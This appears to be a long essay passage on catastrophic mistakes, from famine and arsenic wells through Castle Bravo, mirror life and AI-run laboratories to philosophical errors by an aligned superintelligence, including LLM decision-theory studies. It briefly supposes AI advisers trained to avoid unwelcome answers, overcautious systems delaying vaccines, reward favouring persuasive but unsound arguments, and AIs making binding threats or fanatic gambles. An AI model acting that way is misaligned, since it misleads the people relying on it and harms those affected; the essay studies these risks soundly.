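Satellites can now show the condition of crops while they are still growing, and software can turn the images into a harvest estimate within weeks. Meng and colleagues describe a government that often needed more than a year to learn how much grain had been grown. An AI system with up-to-date data could have found a gap between forecast and harvest before anyone collected the grain.

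An AI adviser also has no career to lose, so it could warn a leader of a coming famine where a minister might fear Peng's fate, provided its developer had not trained it to avoid unwelcome answers. But Peng did give his warning, and it changed nothing. A government that punishes ministers for bad news can also replace a model that reports it, or rephrase the question to get a more welcome answer.

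AI might have been most useful in Bangladesh. Researchers in Taiwan had linked arsenic in well water to skin cancer by 1968, before UNICEF's programme began. A system drawing on both medical literature and engineering manuals could have suggested testing the well water for arsenic. In 1987, it could also have flagged that patients from Bangladesh were turning up in Calcutta with arsenic poisoning.

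Whether it would have done so depends on how someone asked. The same literature contained the standard list of tests, which left out arsenic, and a model asked how to check a well might have repeated that list. A better question would have been what could make the water dangerous even if it passed every test. AI makes it easy to ask such questions about every large plan, but it would also produce many false leads, and someone would still have to pay for the laboratory work.

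After the famine, China's government kept its rigid quota system but cut the share of the harvest it took to about 10% by 1965, and bought grain abroad to feed the cities. These changes did not depend on better forecasts. Harvests fell again in later years, though never as steeply as in 1959, and there was no further famine. An AI planner could work under a similar limit on how much of a country's food or water any one plan may commit, so that a wrong forecast still leaves people with enough to live on.

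## Research accidents, from Castle Bravo to AI-run science

On March 1, 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion had about two and a half times the expected force. Unlike the agencies that installed Bangladesh's wells, which had thought of them as a water project, the physicists behind the test knew how dangerous their work was and had calculated the bomb's power in advance.

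The designers of the Castle Bravo test expected a yield of 5 to 6 megatons (million tons of TNT) and got 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would add almost nothing, but it also reacted and supplied much of the energy. Castle Bravo remains the largest American nuclear explosion, according to a Defense Threat Reduction Agency history.

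Fallout drifted over inhabited islands, including Rongelap Atoll, and the American authorities took about two days to evacuate the people there. Within a week, they had begun a secret medical study of the islanders. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Rongelap's people later returned, but left again in 1985 because they feared contamination. The accident was far from a catastrophe in the sense used here, but the physicists overlooked a reaction in their own fuel despite having every reason to be careful.

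### The calculation that was right

An earlier safety calculation about nuclear explosions had been correct. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Before the first test, on July 16, 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would wipe out all life. Physicists already knew by then that it could not, according to Bethe's account in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

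Such a reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. In a 1946 report, three physicists, including Teller, found that the losses always exceeded the gains, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the highest temperatures they considered. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures, and the estimate left out an effect that would have widened the margin. The physicists still recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

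Eight years later, Castle Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5. Leading physicists could therefore make errors larger than some of the margins they relied on. The comparison doesn't show that the atmosphere was ever in danger, because the two numbers measure different things.

### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem with safety estimates. When experts calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, that figure assumes that their argument is sound. The real chance also depends on what happens if it is not. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

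P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, the figure in the experts' report. The formula multiplies this by the chance that the argument is sound, then adds the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose the report's estimate is one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million. The total is about a hundred times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change it. Even a proof that the disaster was impossible would leave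 the total at about one in 10 million if the proof had the same chance of being wrong.

A second, independent safety argument would help much more, because both would have to fail. But if AI systems write both arguments, the arguments may share a flaw, because models often make the same errors. The table continues the invented example, with a second argument as reliable as the first and a one in 10,000 chance of disaster if both are flawed.

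| Safety arguments | Chance that all are flawed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 900 million |
| Two, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 million |

Flaws do seem to be at least as common as one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to calculate correctly, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

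Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds: slips in calculation, models that leave out something important, and errors in the underlying theory. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the physicists understood the relevant theory but did not apply it to lithium-7. When Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, the theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

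### Particle colliders and the limits of the formula

Physicists have faced this problem with particle colliders, which smash particles together. Before the RHIC collider in New York began operating, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. A safety study put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without visible harm. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

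The safety argument did contain a flaw, although its conclusion was still true. Five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion a year, far below the original limit.

Physicists worried that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes, and they offered several arguments that it was safe, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is that reliable, so the figure is very weak evidence about the actual risk. The collider has run for years without harm, but that was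 by far the most likely result under any of these estimates.

The weakest part of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the example, lowering it from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million would bring the total almost back to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to use for a collider. A reader who thinks the feared disaster is physically absurd can therefore accept the formula without worrying.

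Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That helps with warnings about AI as a whole, but not with deciding which of 10,000 routine AI-planned experiments deserves a second look. For that, a laboratory needs a plausible way in which the experiment could do great harm.

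### Mirror life

Biologists recently found such a mechanism in research that many of them had supported. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses only one form in its DNA and only one in its proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite form in both. None exists, and existing life could not evolve into one, so it could only come from a laboratory.

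Some researchers wanted to create mirror organisms out of curiosity, and others hoped for new medicines. Mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body, so they could be useful as long-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might have produced them. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million in 2019 to a group that aimed to design mirror cells and deploy them safely. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

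In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to eat them. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They said research on mirror-image drugs should continue.

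Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, is not convinced. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and would not survive well. Ireland also describes the evidence about immune defences as less certain than some other parts of the case. Scientists can study that question with individual molecules, without making an organism.

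Most estimates put a mirror organism 10 to 30 years away, so this looks like a success for human foresight, though the warning took a long time to have any effect. Researchers had pointed out the danger in the journal *Science* in 1992, 27 years before the American grant. According to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the later investigation began partly because someone in the biosecurity group of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, suggested it. A technical report that accompanied the 2024 warning, cited in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, concluded that well-intentioned research would probably have led to mirror life by default if nobody had raised serious concerns.

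Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. If they are right, r, the chance of reversing the harm in the formula for expected catastrophes, would be close to zero. Staged deployment would offer little protection, because even the smallest stage would require creating a mirror organism.

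### What governments and funders have decided

Since the warning, most of the change has been voluntary. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* reports no known scientist who still has the long-term goal of creating mirror life. Several American funders have said they will not pay for such work. A 2025 biotechnology conference issued a statement against creating mirror life without convincing evidence of safety, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. According to UNU, the UN's university, scientific advisers to the United Nations consider the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

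The strongest government measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for several kinds of research that make biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list. It doesn't prohibit privately funded work, and doing so would require further legal action. As of September, no government had banned mirror life research by law, according to Huxiu's Chinese article about the policy, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

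Scientists disagree about the policy as a whole. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported stricter rules, said in the Chinese article that it could turn out too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories could hold back research on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

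International rules are still at an early stage. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations, and its four co-chairs include the head of the European Research Council and the head of a research institute in Shenzhen. Chinese participation matters because a ban in one country would not prevent an accident in another. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to work openly with China and commit clearly to not developing mirror life itself.

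### Has a research accident already killed a million people?

DeepMind's case for setting mistakes aside depends on human error rarely having caused severe harm, but research accidents may be an exception. Some people believe that Covid-19, which killed many millions, escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. If the first group is right, a research accident has already passed the threshold for a catastrophe several times over.

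The influenza pandemic of 1977 is a smaller but less disputed example. The virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, which is very hard to explain by natural evolution. In a 2015 review of the evidence, Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall thought a vaccine trial was a more likely source than a laboratory leak. Either would have been a mistake by people trying to prevent disease. A common but rough estimate is that the pandemic killed 700,000 people.

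### What changes when AI runs the experiments

AI can plan experiments faster than people can, and automated laboratories can carry them out with little human work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical reactions to find a cheaper way of making proteins, and that Ginkgo's robots had run them. The stakes were low because the reactions used no living cells. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design, but a design could pass that check and still be unsafe.

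An automated laboratory can also misjudge what it has made. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots and AI had produced 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of them was new. They attributed the error largely to the software, which had misread X-ray measurements and mistaken known compounds for unknown ones. The mistake harmed nobody, but a similar one in a laboratory working with bacteria could leave people unaware of what the robots had grown.

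If the number of experiments grows but the number of reviewers doesn't, risk can grow faster than the number of experiments. Suppose one project in a million would cause a catastrophe, and careful review stops 90% of such projects. With 1,000 projects a year, all reviewed, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.0001 a year. If AI raises the number of projects to 10,000 and reviewers can still examine only 1,000, the expected number rises to 0.0091 a year, 91 times as high. These figures are invented, but the new American policy does rely on slow human judgment. It gives an independent panel a target of 90 days for each review. It also requires lead researchers to stop work at once and report within 24 hours if a project unexpectedly falls into a prohibited category, which assumes that someone is following the results closely enough to notice.

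Faster research also leaves less time to recognise a danger. Scientists warned about mirror life when it was 10 to 30 years away. If AI made the necessary research five times as fast, the same warning would come two to six years before mirror life could be created, and a delay like the one after 1992 would use up all of that time.

AI can already design simple biological agents. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that an AI model called Evo had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300, and 16 worked. As a precaution, Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. This makes the model less likely to produce a dangerous virus by accident, but it only excludes types of virus that people already know to avoid.

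The American policy doesn't restrict purely computational design unless it involves foreign institutions or countries on a government list. Its restrictions apply once a project plans to make a prohibited agent. This is reasonable, since a genome on a computer can't infect anyone, but it means most review happens at the last step before the physical experiment. The White House will also set up a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

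In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in calling for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They were mainly concerned about people who want biological weapons. Screening would also stop some honest mistakes, because suppliers would question an order that resembled a known danger even if the customer had not recognised it. But screening works largely by comparing orders with known dangers, so a hazard that nobody has thought of would be hard to detect. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that the screening software often missed even known toxins when AI had redesigned them, although an update then caught most of these versions.

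### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped find the flaw in the collider argument, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts and solving global problems together. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

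Among Bostrom's scenarios, only what he calls a "type-0" vulnerability involves a mistake. It is a technology with a hidden danger, so that people who mean no harm cause devastation by using it. His examples include the fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Another scenario involves misuse: nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make at home, and a few people use them to destroy cities. Others involve structural risks, where governments have strong reasons to strike first, or millions of people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster.

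A catastrophe from mirror life could result from a mistake or from misuse. If mirror bacteria escaped from a laboratory whose researchers thought the bacteria were harmless, the disaster would be a mistake. If the researchers contained them safely but someone else later copied the method to make a weapon, it would be misuse, even if an AI system had innocently made the original discovery. An estimate of the risk from mistakes should include only the first case, so it will be smaller than the total risk from AI-assisted discovery, and perhaps much smaller.

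Bostrom's proposed remedies have drawn the most criticism. They include far more effective global governance and, in the extreme case, surveillance of everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could support tyranny, and the economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in 2008 that a world government set up to prevent catastrophes might become a permanent totalitarian state. This objection is serious for home-made weapons, where anyone might be a threat, but it has less force for accidental discoveries, because researchers don't want to cause a disaster and would usually welcome a credible warning.

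The physicist David Deutsch makes a different objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that civilisations have mostly perished because they knew too little, and that slowing down research would leave people exposed to dangers that knowledge could have removed. For example, an asteroid could have struck at any time in history, and only recent science gives people a chance of deflecting one. On this view, research can also provide protection against the catastrophic technologies it produces.

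The comparison with an urn is also misleading because people don't draw inventions blindly. Biologists recognised mirror life as a possible danger decades before anyone could make it. Faster research brings dangerous discoveries sooner, but does not by itself increase the number that are possible. The total risk rises only if people, or AI systems, get worse at examining each one in advance.

A long history without a type-0 disaster is some evidence against the hypothesis, but Tegmark and Bostrom's point about colliders applies here too, because nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone. The history is better evidence about accidents that kill a million people, since billions would survive to record them.

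### Could AI find the hazards first?

AI might also make research accidents less likely. Shah and colleagues thought that an AI might have missed the danger of mirror life without scientists' warnings, but one such warning had been in print since 1992. A system that searched the literature before each grant was awarded could well have found it, without needing any scientific insight.

AI could also check safety arguments. Software can already verify long chains of mathematics, so calculation errors should become much rarer. That would remove some of the ways the 30-step collider argument could go wrong, but it would not prevent the model from missing an assumption, which is how both that argument and Castle Bravo's failed.

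To prevent the error in 1954, an AI system would have had to question an assumption the physicists took for granted. It could have listed the assumptions behind the prediction and worked out how much each would matter if wrong. The fuel was about 60% lithium-7, so the assumption that lithium-7 would do almost nothing should have been near the top of the list. A measurement could then have tested it. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar exercise with people, in which one team defends a safety assessment and another tries to show that there is a danger. AI would reduce the labor enough to do this for far more experiments, provided that the two sides don't use models that miss the same errors.

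Warnings can also do harm by delaying useful research. In 2025, the US government suspended 40 research projects over concerns about dangerous experiments, and about half of them dealt with tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. But it kills more than a million people a year, so an overcautious system that delayed a good vaccine by one year could cause as many deaths as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

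## Philosophical mistakes by an aligned superintelligence

The physicists behind Castle Bravo could have tested their assumption about lithium-7 with a measurement, but some mistakes can't be caught that way. Suppose people build an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than any human and sincerely tries to do what is good for them. They ask it to decide how to use the resources of distant galaxies. Even with excellent science, it would have to answer questions that no experiment has settled, such as whether a computer simulation of a person feels anything.

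Suppose an aligned superintelligence has to decide whether simulated people are conscious, a question nobody can answer for it. If it concludes that they are, it might send out probes to turn distant star systems into computers that run trillions of happy simulated lives. If that conclusion is wrong, nobody experiences those lives and the resources are wasted. The opposite error might be worse. If the AI wrongly concludes that simulated minds feel nothing, people might create and delete billions of suffering ones without considering their welfare.

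If the probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and people discover the error after 1,000 years, a recall signal would need another 99,000 years to catch up. The chance of reversing the harm, r in the formula for expected catastrophes, would be close to zero.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long warned about such errors. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argued that a good long-term future depends on right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He first saw three ways for AI to get them right, and later added two that other people had suggested:

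1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of them.
4. Humanity stops technological progress before it settles space, and spends thousands or millions of years reflecting.
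5. AI systems stay under their users' control, enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually, and nothing disastrous happens in the meantime.

Dai thinks something would probably go wrong on each route. Philosophers have debated some of these questions for more than two thousand years, so they are unlikely to settle them before advanced AI arrives. How philosophical reasoning works is an unsolved philosophical problem. A long pause would require rivals to cooperate even though each could gain by breaking the agreement.

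Learning from people is closest to how developers train AI now, but philosophy gives a learner very little feedback. A bridge collapse shows an engineer that the design was wrong, and the arsenic in Bangladesh's wells eventually made people ill, but a wrong theory of consciousness may never cause a visible failure. People seem to make progress in philosophy, for example in coming to reject slavery, but nobody can write down the method they used. Developers therefore have to reward the arguments that human judges find convincing, even though these can be unsound.

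As an invented example, suppose judges accept 90% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, and a model writes ten unsound arguments for each sound one because unsound ones are easier to write. Out of 10 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones, the judges would accept 9 sound and 10 unsound. More than half of the arguments that earn a reward would then be unsound, even though the judges are right 90% of the time. Further training would strengthen whatever made the rewarded arguments persuasive.

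Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper that set mistakes aside, was most hopeful about AI that stays under human control. In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argued that people who cared about philosophy could use such an AI to help solve these problems, and would watch for unwanted changes in their own values. He also had what he called a fragile intuition that AI might narrow the gap between technology and philosophy, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and leave much room for improvement.

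Dai replied that an AI's questions could themselves corrupt the values of the people answering them. He also expected companies to spend more on technical skill, because customers want it more. Another commenter asked whether a fairly good future really needs so much philosophy. Dai granted that people might get lucky, but he did not want to rely on luck.

### Training an AI to do philosophy well

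In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith treats philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, which makes it a problem of out-of-distribution behaviour. Carlsmith works on Claude's values at Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views. One example is whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing morality to this case, but people still care that an AI does so in a way they would endorse after reflection. Carlsmith expects advanced AI to be able to reason like this, but he is more worried about whether it will, since an AI could know how people would reason and still reason differently.

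Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve philosophy before building superintelligence. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disastrous results, and an AI that is unsure can often ask for guidance. An error becomes an existential catastrophe only if it puts civilisation on the wrong path more or less permanently.

His main example of such a high-stakes question is what counts as manipulation. A superintelligence might foresee that people would approve or reject a plan depending on how it described the plan. Asking them which description is fairer raises the same difficulty, because their answer could depend on how that question is worded. In other cases the plan may be too complicated for people to understand, or there may be no time to ask.

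Carlsmith recommends training on excellent examples of human philosophy, studying how AI systems reason when given time to reflect, and using AI to help with both. In a comment on the essay, Dai objected that human examples and judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and that if AI overtook people in most fields but lagged in philosophy, it might be too late to stop. Dai also argued that human traditions contradict each other, so developers would have to impose one on everybody or somehow reproduce them all.

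*Can AI do philosophy?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more hopeful. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could do it quickly. Very capable AI could also devise clever ways to produce better philosophers. Since people know some philosophy, an AI could presumably copy whatever lets them know it. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros think AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did.

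Copying human ability in philosophy would be valuable, but people would struggle to recognise philosophy better than their own. Opposition to slavery once seemed weird to many people, and people might likewise reject any moral conclusion that seems weird to them and lock in something mediocre. A podcast from Forethought discusses both problems.

### Newcomb's problem

A well-known disagreement in decision theory, the study of rational choice, could matter a great deal to an AI. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the closed box, or both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

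Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about the outcome. The expected payoffs are

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice brings about. The predictor has already acted, so let q be the chance that the million is in the box. One box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and both are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

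In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually end up richer. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes would gain by taking both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. New analyses still appear, such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

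Few people meet such a predictor, but an AI may often deal with copies of itself, and a copy's choice is very good evidence of the AI's own choice. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* uses a simple game to show what is at stake. Two copies separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first copy's points, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
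|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Under causal reasoning, each copy should defect, because defecting earns it one more point whatever the other does. Both then get nothing, although they could have had a point each by cooperating. Under evidential reasoning, the choice depends on s, the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth an expected 2s − 1 points and defecting 2 − 2s, so cooperation is better when s is above 75%.

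This makes evidential reasoning risky as well. If an AI believed that another system would match its choice 90% of the time, but the true figure was 50%, it would cooperate and earn an average of 0 points instead of 1. Carlsmith suggests that an AI with the wrong approach to decision theory could cause a catastrophe in a negotiation or conflict.

### Near-certain loss for an enormous prize

An AI could also do great harm by following a respected rule consistently. Most people who make decisions under uncertainty learn to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose an AI can secure good lives for 10 billion people, or take a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁰ good lives and otherwise none. The gamble's expected value is

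10²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹

or 100 billion lives, ten times as many as the safe option. An AI that maximised expected value would take the gamble, and the chance that everyone would lose everything is 99.9999999%.

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a vast reward for his wallet. The mugger can make the reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts, however strong they are. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bargains fanaticism.

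Fanaticism is hard to reject. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly with a step-by-step argument. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a much larger prize. Suppose we start with a certain prize, and each step multiplies the chance of winning by 0.99 and the prize by ten. After 2,000 steps, the chance is about one in 540 million. Anyone who accepts every step, and thinks "better than" is transitive, has to prefer this gamble to the certain prize.

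One solution is to cap how much value any outcome can have. If nothing can be worth more than a trillion lives, the gamble above is worth only 1,000 lives and the AI refuses it. But a world that already had a trillion happy people would then gain nothing from another trillion. Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in a million. The AI would then ignore each of 10,000 separate hazards that had a one-in-two-million chance of ending civilisation, although together they would pose a risk of about 0.5%. Both solutions have absurd results of their own, and philosophers have not agreed on which is least bad.

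### Commitment races

Two well-meaning AI systems could also do harm by making binding commitments too early, a danger Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An AI might be able to alter its own program so that it can't back down from a demand. If a rival sees this and can do nothing about it, the rival's best response is to give way.

Suppose two AI systems, each acting for a different country, have to divide 100 units of some resource, and each can bind itself to demand 70. If neither does, they take 50 each. If only one does, the other accepts 30. If both do, they fight and destroy everything. Let q be the chance that the other side binds itself. A system then gets 70(1 − q) units on average if it binds itself and 50(1 − q) + 30q if it doesn't, so binding is better when q is below 40%.

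If each side therefore binds itself 40% of the time, both do so, and fight, in 16% of such disputes. Neither wants a fight, and across these disputes each side gets an average of 42 units, instead of the 50 it would get if both waited. Speed makes this worse, because the first side to bind itself gets 70 units if the other notices in time, so each AI has a reason to bind itself before it has thought carefully or even learned much about the other side.

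An AI could instead bind itself to a rule, such as accepting any fair division and resisting threats. But two systems would still clash if one thought its fair share was 60 units and the other thought its own was 55. A commitment race also requires AI systems to be able to prove to each other that they have bound themselves, which may be difficult. So far, the evidence for this problem comes from reasoning about simple games, not from observed cases.

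### Decision theory in language models

According to the online post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported in December 2024 that language models with better general abilities and better scores on decision theory questions were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The researchers' test is now called DTBench. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% of DTBench's scored questions correctly, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. The trend in models' preferences has also continued. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic found that more capable models leaned more towards evidential theory.

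Kundu and colleagues also had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never cooperated above that level. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, which is the error that makes evidential reasoning lead to worse outcomes. The researchers sampled each decision only ten times, and several of the models were small, cheap versions.

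In the Kimi experiment, researchers found that training a model in simple games can change its philosophical views as a side effect. They trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, in games against copies of itself with the payoffs in the table above. They sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight attempts cooperated and eight defected, each cooperator would average about −0.07 points and each defector about 1.07. Training therefore favoured defection, even though a group does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

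After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked in the abstract. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and 2 switched the other way. The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models in games this close to the twin dilemma, and they don't know how large the effect would be in more realistic training.

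In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each favoured functional decision theory in all 100 of its answers. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the reasoning it shares with its copies and predictors, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. This agreement is weak evidence that the theory is right, because models from different companies share many errors and were trained on many of the same texts.

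### Would a wise AI avoid these errors?

If a superintelligence gave simulated people a 60% chance of being conscious, it might avoid staking whole galaxies on that answer. But the estimate itself may be unreliable, because an AI learns to judge its own confidence from cases in which it finds out whether it was right. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on 60% of the days to which they gave a 60% chance of rain, but nobody can check what share of the philosophical theories that an AI rated at 60% are true. Admitting uncertainty also makes it harder to avoid fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision, because an AI that admits uncertainty will rarely give such a payoff a probability of exactly zero.

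An uncertain AI could also put off irreversible decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill told Rob Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone can detect them. Waiting would give up very little of the universe. Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe people could ever affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so 1,000 years of reflection would lose about one part in 5 million.

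This is probably the best of the replies, and it would prevent the disaster with the probes. It works less well if a rival is ready to act, because the rival may claim the resources or bind itself to a demand while the AI waits. Some decisions also can't wait. If people are already running simulated minds, leaving the minds' moral status open for 1,000 years means treating them in the meantime either as if they matter morally or as if they don't.

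The AI could defer to people instead. Deferring would stop it from imposing a theory that everyone rejects and would leave people free to change their minds. Shah's hopes for AI under human control depend on such deference. But people might choose wrongly even without AI influence, and the way the AI explains the choice may determine their answer. They may also disagree, and then the AI has to decide whose opinion counts. If the question is which minds matter morally, that decision already assumes part of the answer, because the beings whose moral status is in question would have no vote.

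The last reply is that the AI could weigh several moral theories by how likely each is to be true. Suppose it is 99% confident in a theory on which plan A is better by 10 units, and 1% confident in a theory on which plan B is better by a million. The weighted advantages are 9.9 units for A and 10,000 for B, so the AI would choose B even though it is almost certain of the theory that favors A. It is also unclear whether a unit means the same in both theories.

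Bostrom has suggested a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability and no theory can win just because it assigns enormous stakes to a choice. The result depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority voting, the delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could pass a plan that is monstrous according to every other theory. A rule that required more agreement would prevent this but might block almost every plan. The AI would have to choose the rule, which is another philosophical question.

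### Why testing does not reach these errors

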